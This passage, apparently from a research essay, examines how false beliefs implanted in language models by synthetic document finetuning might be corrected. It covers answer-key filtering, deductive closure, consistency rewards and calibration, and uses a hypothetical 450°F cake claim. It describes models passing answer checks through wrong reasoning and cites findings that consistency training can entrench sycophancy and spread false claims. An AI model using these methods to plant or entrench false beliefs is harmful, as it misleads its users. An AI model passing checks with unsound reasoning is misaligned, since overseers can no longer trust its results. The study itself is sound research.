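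Chauhan and colleagues call such lists neighbours, meaning items close to the false belief on which the old misreading happened to give the right count. In the run that reached a truth rate of 0.88, the share of neighbour samples with too high a count rose from 7% to 46%. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each neighbour, its score fell from 37 out of 50 to 23. If the test had included only lists containing n, these errors would not have appeared and the correction would have looked nearly complete.

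The training tasks may explain the new rule. In nearly every correction, the right answer was the old count plus the number of copies of n. This fits both the true rule and a rule that includes the nearest value at or above n. Lists without n would have distinguished the two, but only four of the 10,924 tasks on this topic had one. The filter could also have discarded some of these tasks, because its formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model gets right 99% of the time has the same 8% chance of passing as one it gets right 1% of the time.

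The reasoning that the model trained on was also often wrong. In 241 of the 840 selected traces that the researchers examined on this topic, the model began by stating the false reading. In 95, it listed a value above the limit but still reached the right number. In one trace, it counted 7, 1, 13 and 7 as the values below 9 and got four, which matches the answer key. The filter checked only final answers, so it kept this trace just as it would have kept one with sound reasoning.

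Rewarding the right answer might not teach a model to correct itself. The model could learn to answer 350°F through reasoning that still assumes the 450°F claim is true, and then fail when the question changes.

Correcting the model's beliefs about Python led to similar errors, though less consistently. In Python, the remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0. After training with answer keys from executed or checked programs, the model gave the divisor, here 9, as the remainder in 29% to 38% of samples on such problems, compared with 10% before. On the tasks that had exposed its old belief, the right answer was always the old remainder plus the divisor, and the model seems to have added the divisor even when the remainder was already correct. One control run showed some of the same error, so the corrective tasks can't be its only cause. A new rounding error appeared in only one of the two runs.

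Training against the cake claim would need a comparable check. A model that had learned to lower every oven temperature would pass the cake test but give too low a temperature for pizza, which bakes well at 450°F.

### The model still writes the questions

The obvious remedy is to train on neighbouring cases too. Chauhan and colleagues used topics that explicitly asked for lists without n in half of the "at most n" requests. The planted model produced 2,061 checkable tasks on these topics, and every list contained n. In a single round, the unplanted model left n out in 27% of its tasks, so the planted model never left n out because of the planting, whose examples always included it.

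The planted model often changed the task description instead of the list. It added an assumption that the list violated, or a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count". With that clause, "fewer than n" is the correct reading of the task, so even the unplanted model's program matches the false belief.

The researchers had assumed that when the two programs gave the same answer, n must be missing from the list. So in one run they trained on such tasks even when the model succeeded in all eight attempts, which rewarded the misreading. The truth rate reached only 0.10 after three rounds. They can't separate the effect of rewarding the misreading from the effect of having fewer useful tasks in that run, and they never tested training on real neighbours.

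An independent answer key therefore doesn't make the whole training loop independent of the model's beliefs. A model trained on 40,000 documents about 450°F ovens might write exercises that assume the claim, such as how to preheat an oven to the standard 450°F. Even a perfect key wouldn't expose the belief in such an exercise. It's plausible that a model would write exercises like this, because SDF models do reason from their claims in related tasks, but nobody in these studies had an SDF model write its own exercises.

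### Training on the consequences of a claim

Another approach uses logical consistency, rather than an answer key, to choose the training data. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts with a statement, which the model itself can supply. The model writes further statements that follow from it and others that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each is true. A program picks the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no contradiction, and the model trains on the statements labelled true.

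Deductive closure training makes a model look for contradictions every time, whereas nothing in the gravity model's calculations prompted it to look. If the model detects that a claim and a fact conflict, the labelling rule also stops it from accepting both, which SDF models often did.

Take a model that gives the 450°F claim a probability of 0.9, and suppose that it writes n statements that contradict the claim, each of which it considers 80% likely. To keep the claim, the program has to label all of these statements false, so this option scores 0.9 × 0.2^n. If it rejects the claim, it can label them all true, which scores 0.1 × 0.8^n. The ratio is

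(0.9 × 0.2^n) / (0.1 × 0.8^n) = 9 / 4^n.

With one contradiction the ratio is 2.25 and the claim survives. With two it is 0.56, and the program labels the claim false.

Accepting statements that follow from the claim doesn't raise this ratio, because the rule also lets them be true when the claim is false. A supposed textbook that recommends 450°F therefore doesn't raise it, unlike in the earlier odds example. This is an advantage over free reasoning, but SDF can still defeat the method by changing the probabilities the model assigns to the contradictions. If the model now assigns each of them a probability of only 30%, the program can label them false without penalty, the ratio stays at 9, and training reinforces the implanted claim. Starting from the true statement about 350°F would be worse, since the model might reject it for conflicting with everything it had learned from the documents.

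The original experiments used Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other things, accuracy rose from 71.7% with ordinary prompting to 83.5% after the model trained on its own labelled statements. Training without the logical check gave 77.5%. The model also contradicted itself less. Given pairs of similar claims of which only one was true, it accepted both in 19.2% of cases, down from 34.4%. Training on the starting statements alone gave 80.0%, and with only three runs per method, the added benefit of training on their consequences is uncertain.

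Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method makes a model more likely to answer a question correctly under two conditions. The model must answer related questions correctly with probability at least r, and seeing a correct related answer must raise its probability of answering the original question correctly from p to at least p/r on average. If p = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the probability must rise to about 0.22, which seems easy. If SDF has corrupted most of the related knowledge, so that r = 0.1, it would have to rise to 2, which is impossible. The method might still help in that case, but the proof no longer applies.

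The same paper shows how well the procedure can spread a falsehood. To make the model adopt counterfactual statements ("edits") from the MQuAKE benchmark, the researchers fixed the edits as true and trained the model on their implications. The test questions required combining an edit with other facts. With ten edits, the best version answered 41.7% of these questions in line with the edits, compared with 0.7% after training on the edits alone. The researchers warn that others could use the method to make false claims logically consistent. SDF with varied documents already has a similar effect.

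Whether deductive closure training favours the truth depends on the statements it starts from and the knowledge the model retains. It should work best on an isolated error surrounded by accurate knowledge, such as one introduced by a mechanistic edit, and worst on a claim implanted with varied documents.

### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat deductive closure training as one case of a more general method. A consistency function φ looks at several of the model's answers together and gives 0 if they fit a required relation, such as agreement between two wordings of a question, and −1 if they don't. One version of the training maximises

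L + λ × φ,

where L is an ordinary training objective, φ is averaged over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

On its own, φ penalizes inconsistency but not falsehood. A model that answers 450°F to both wordings scores 0, and so does a model that answers 350°F to both. The gravity model, which uses a cubic law in calculations and the true law in critiques, would have to become consistent, but it could do so by using either law throughout. If the training questions were mostly physics problems, it might be easier for the model to adopt the cubic law in its critiques too.

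Pres and colleagues recommend keeping an ordinary objective such as L for a related reason: a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving overly cautious answers. With an implanted claim, L also has to supply the correct information. Their example of factual consistency doesn't do this, because they teach a model a new fact and reward it for labelling statements that contradict the fact as false. The same training would help a false claim spread.

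Some self-play loops treat the majority answer among the model's own samples as correct. If a model gives the implanted answer in 60% of independent attempts and the reference fact in the rest, the majority answer will be false 64.8% of the time with three attempts and 73% of the time with nine. Training on these majorities would strengthen the implanted claim, because it rewards whichever answer the model already tends to give. If the model started at 40%, the same training would weaken the claim.

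Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a similar division in an experiment on behaviour. They trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have specific faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 such models. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. But it more often increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, than reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

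Their explanation is that pressure for consistency tends to remove faults that come and go when the prompt or the sampling changes, and to amplify stable ones. They prove a simple version for methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, where the score could be the model's own confidence. Selection reduces a fault if higher-scoring answers are less likely to have it. If they are more likely to have it, selection increases the fault, and drawing more candidates can only make this worse. However, selection doesn't fully explain the reduction in unstable faults, because much of it also occurred when the models trained on their own answers without any selection.

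Africa and Mani didn't test implanted facts. By their reasoning, the outcome for the cake claim would depend on whether the model is more confident when it answers 450°F or 350°F. SDF claims survive rewording, distraction and argument fairly well, so consistency training would probably reinforce many of them. The same training might remove an AlphaEdit edit that already fails on a paraphrase.

Models can also be trained for consistency with an outside source. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes work by Ghosh and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to answer complex fact-checking questions consistently with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Such training could lead a model to reject the 450°F claim if the database covered baking and was accurate. But because the model would learn to agree with the database, an error there would implant a new false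 claim.

### Rewards for admitting doubt

A reward for calibration comes closest to what Slocum and colleagues think is missing, because it pays the model for knowing when it might be wrong. The model states how likely its answer is to be correct, and it scores best if this number matches how often it is in fact correct. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability a, the average penalty is

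(q − a)² + a × (1 − a).

Suppose that a model with the cake claim answers 350°F one time in ten, and that it states its confidence before answering. If its stated confidence is 90%, its expected penalty is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. At 10%, the penalty falls to 0.09. This gives the model a strong incentive to lower its stated confidence, even though it rarely produces the right answer. A calibration reward can thus act on firmly held beliefs that the eight-sample filter would exclude.

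However, this training requires somebody to know that 350°F is right. Pres and colleagues point out that calibration, unlike their other examples, needs an outside source of truth because the model can't determine its own accuracy. If the training treated the model's most common answer as correct, the model would be scored as right 90% of the time, and its best policy would be to express 90% confidence in the implanted claim.

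The training questions also have to include some that the model gets wrong because of a false belief. Otherwise, a model can do well on calibration by learning which subjects it is bad at, such as obscure dates, and remaining confident about familiar ones. It could then stay confident in an implanted claim about baking, because baking is a familiar subject and most of its other answers about it are right.

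Even a successful calibration reward changes only the model's stated confidence. The model could answer 450°F and add that this is probably wrong. To correct the error, it would still have to search for the right temperature, which the reward doesn't reinforce.
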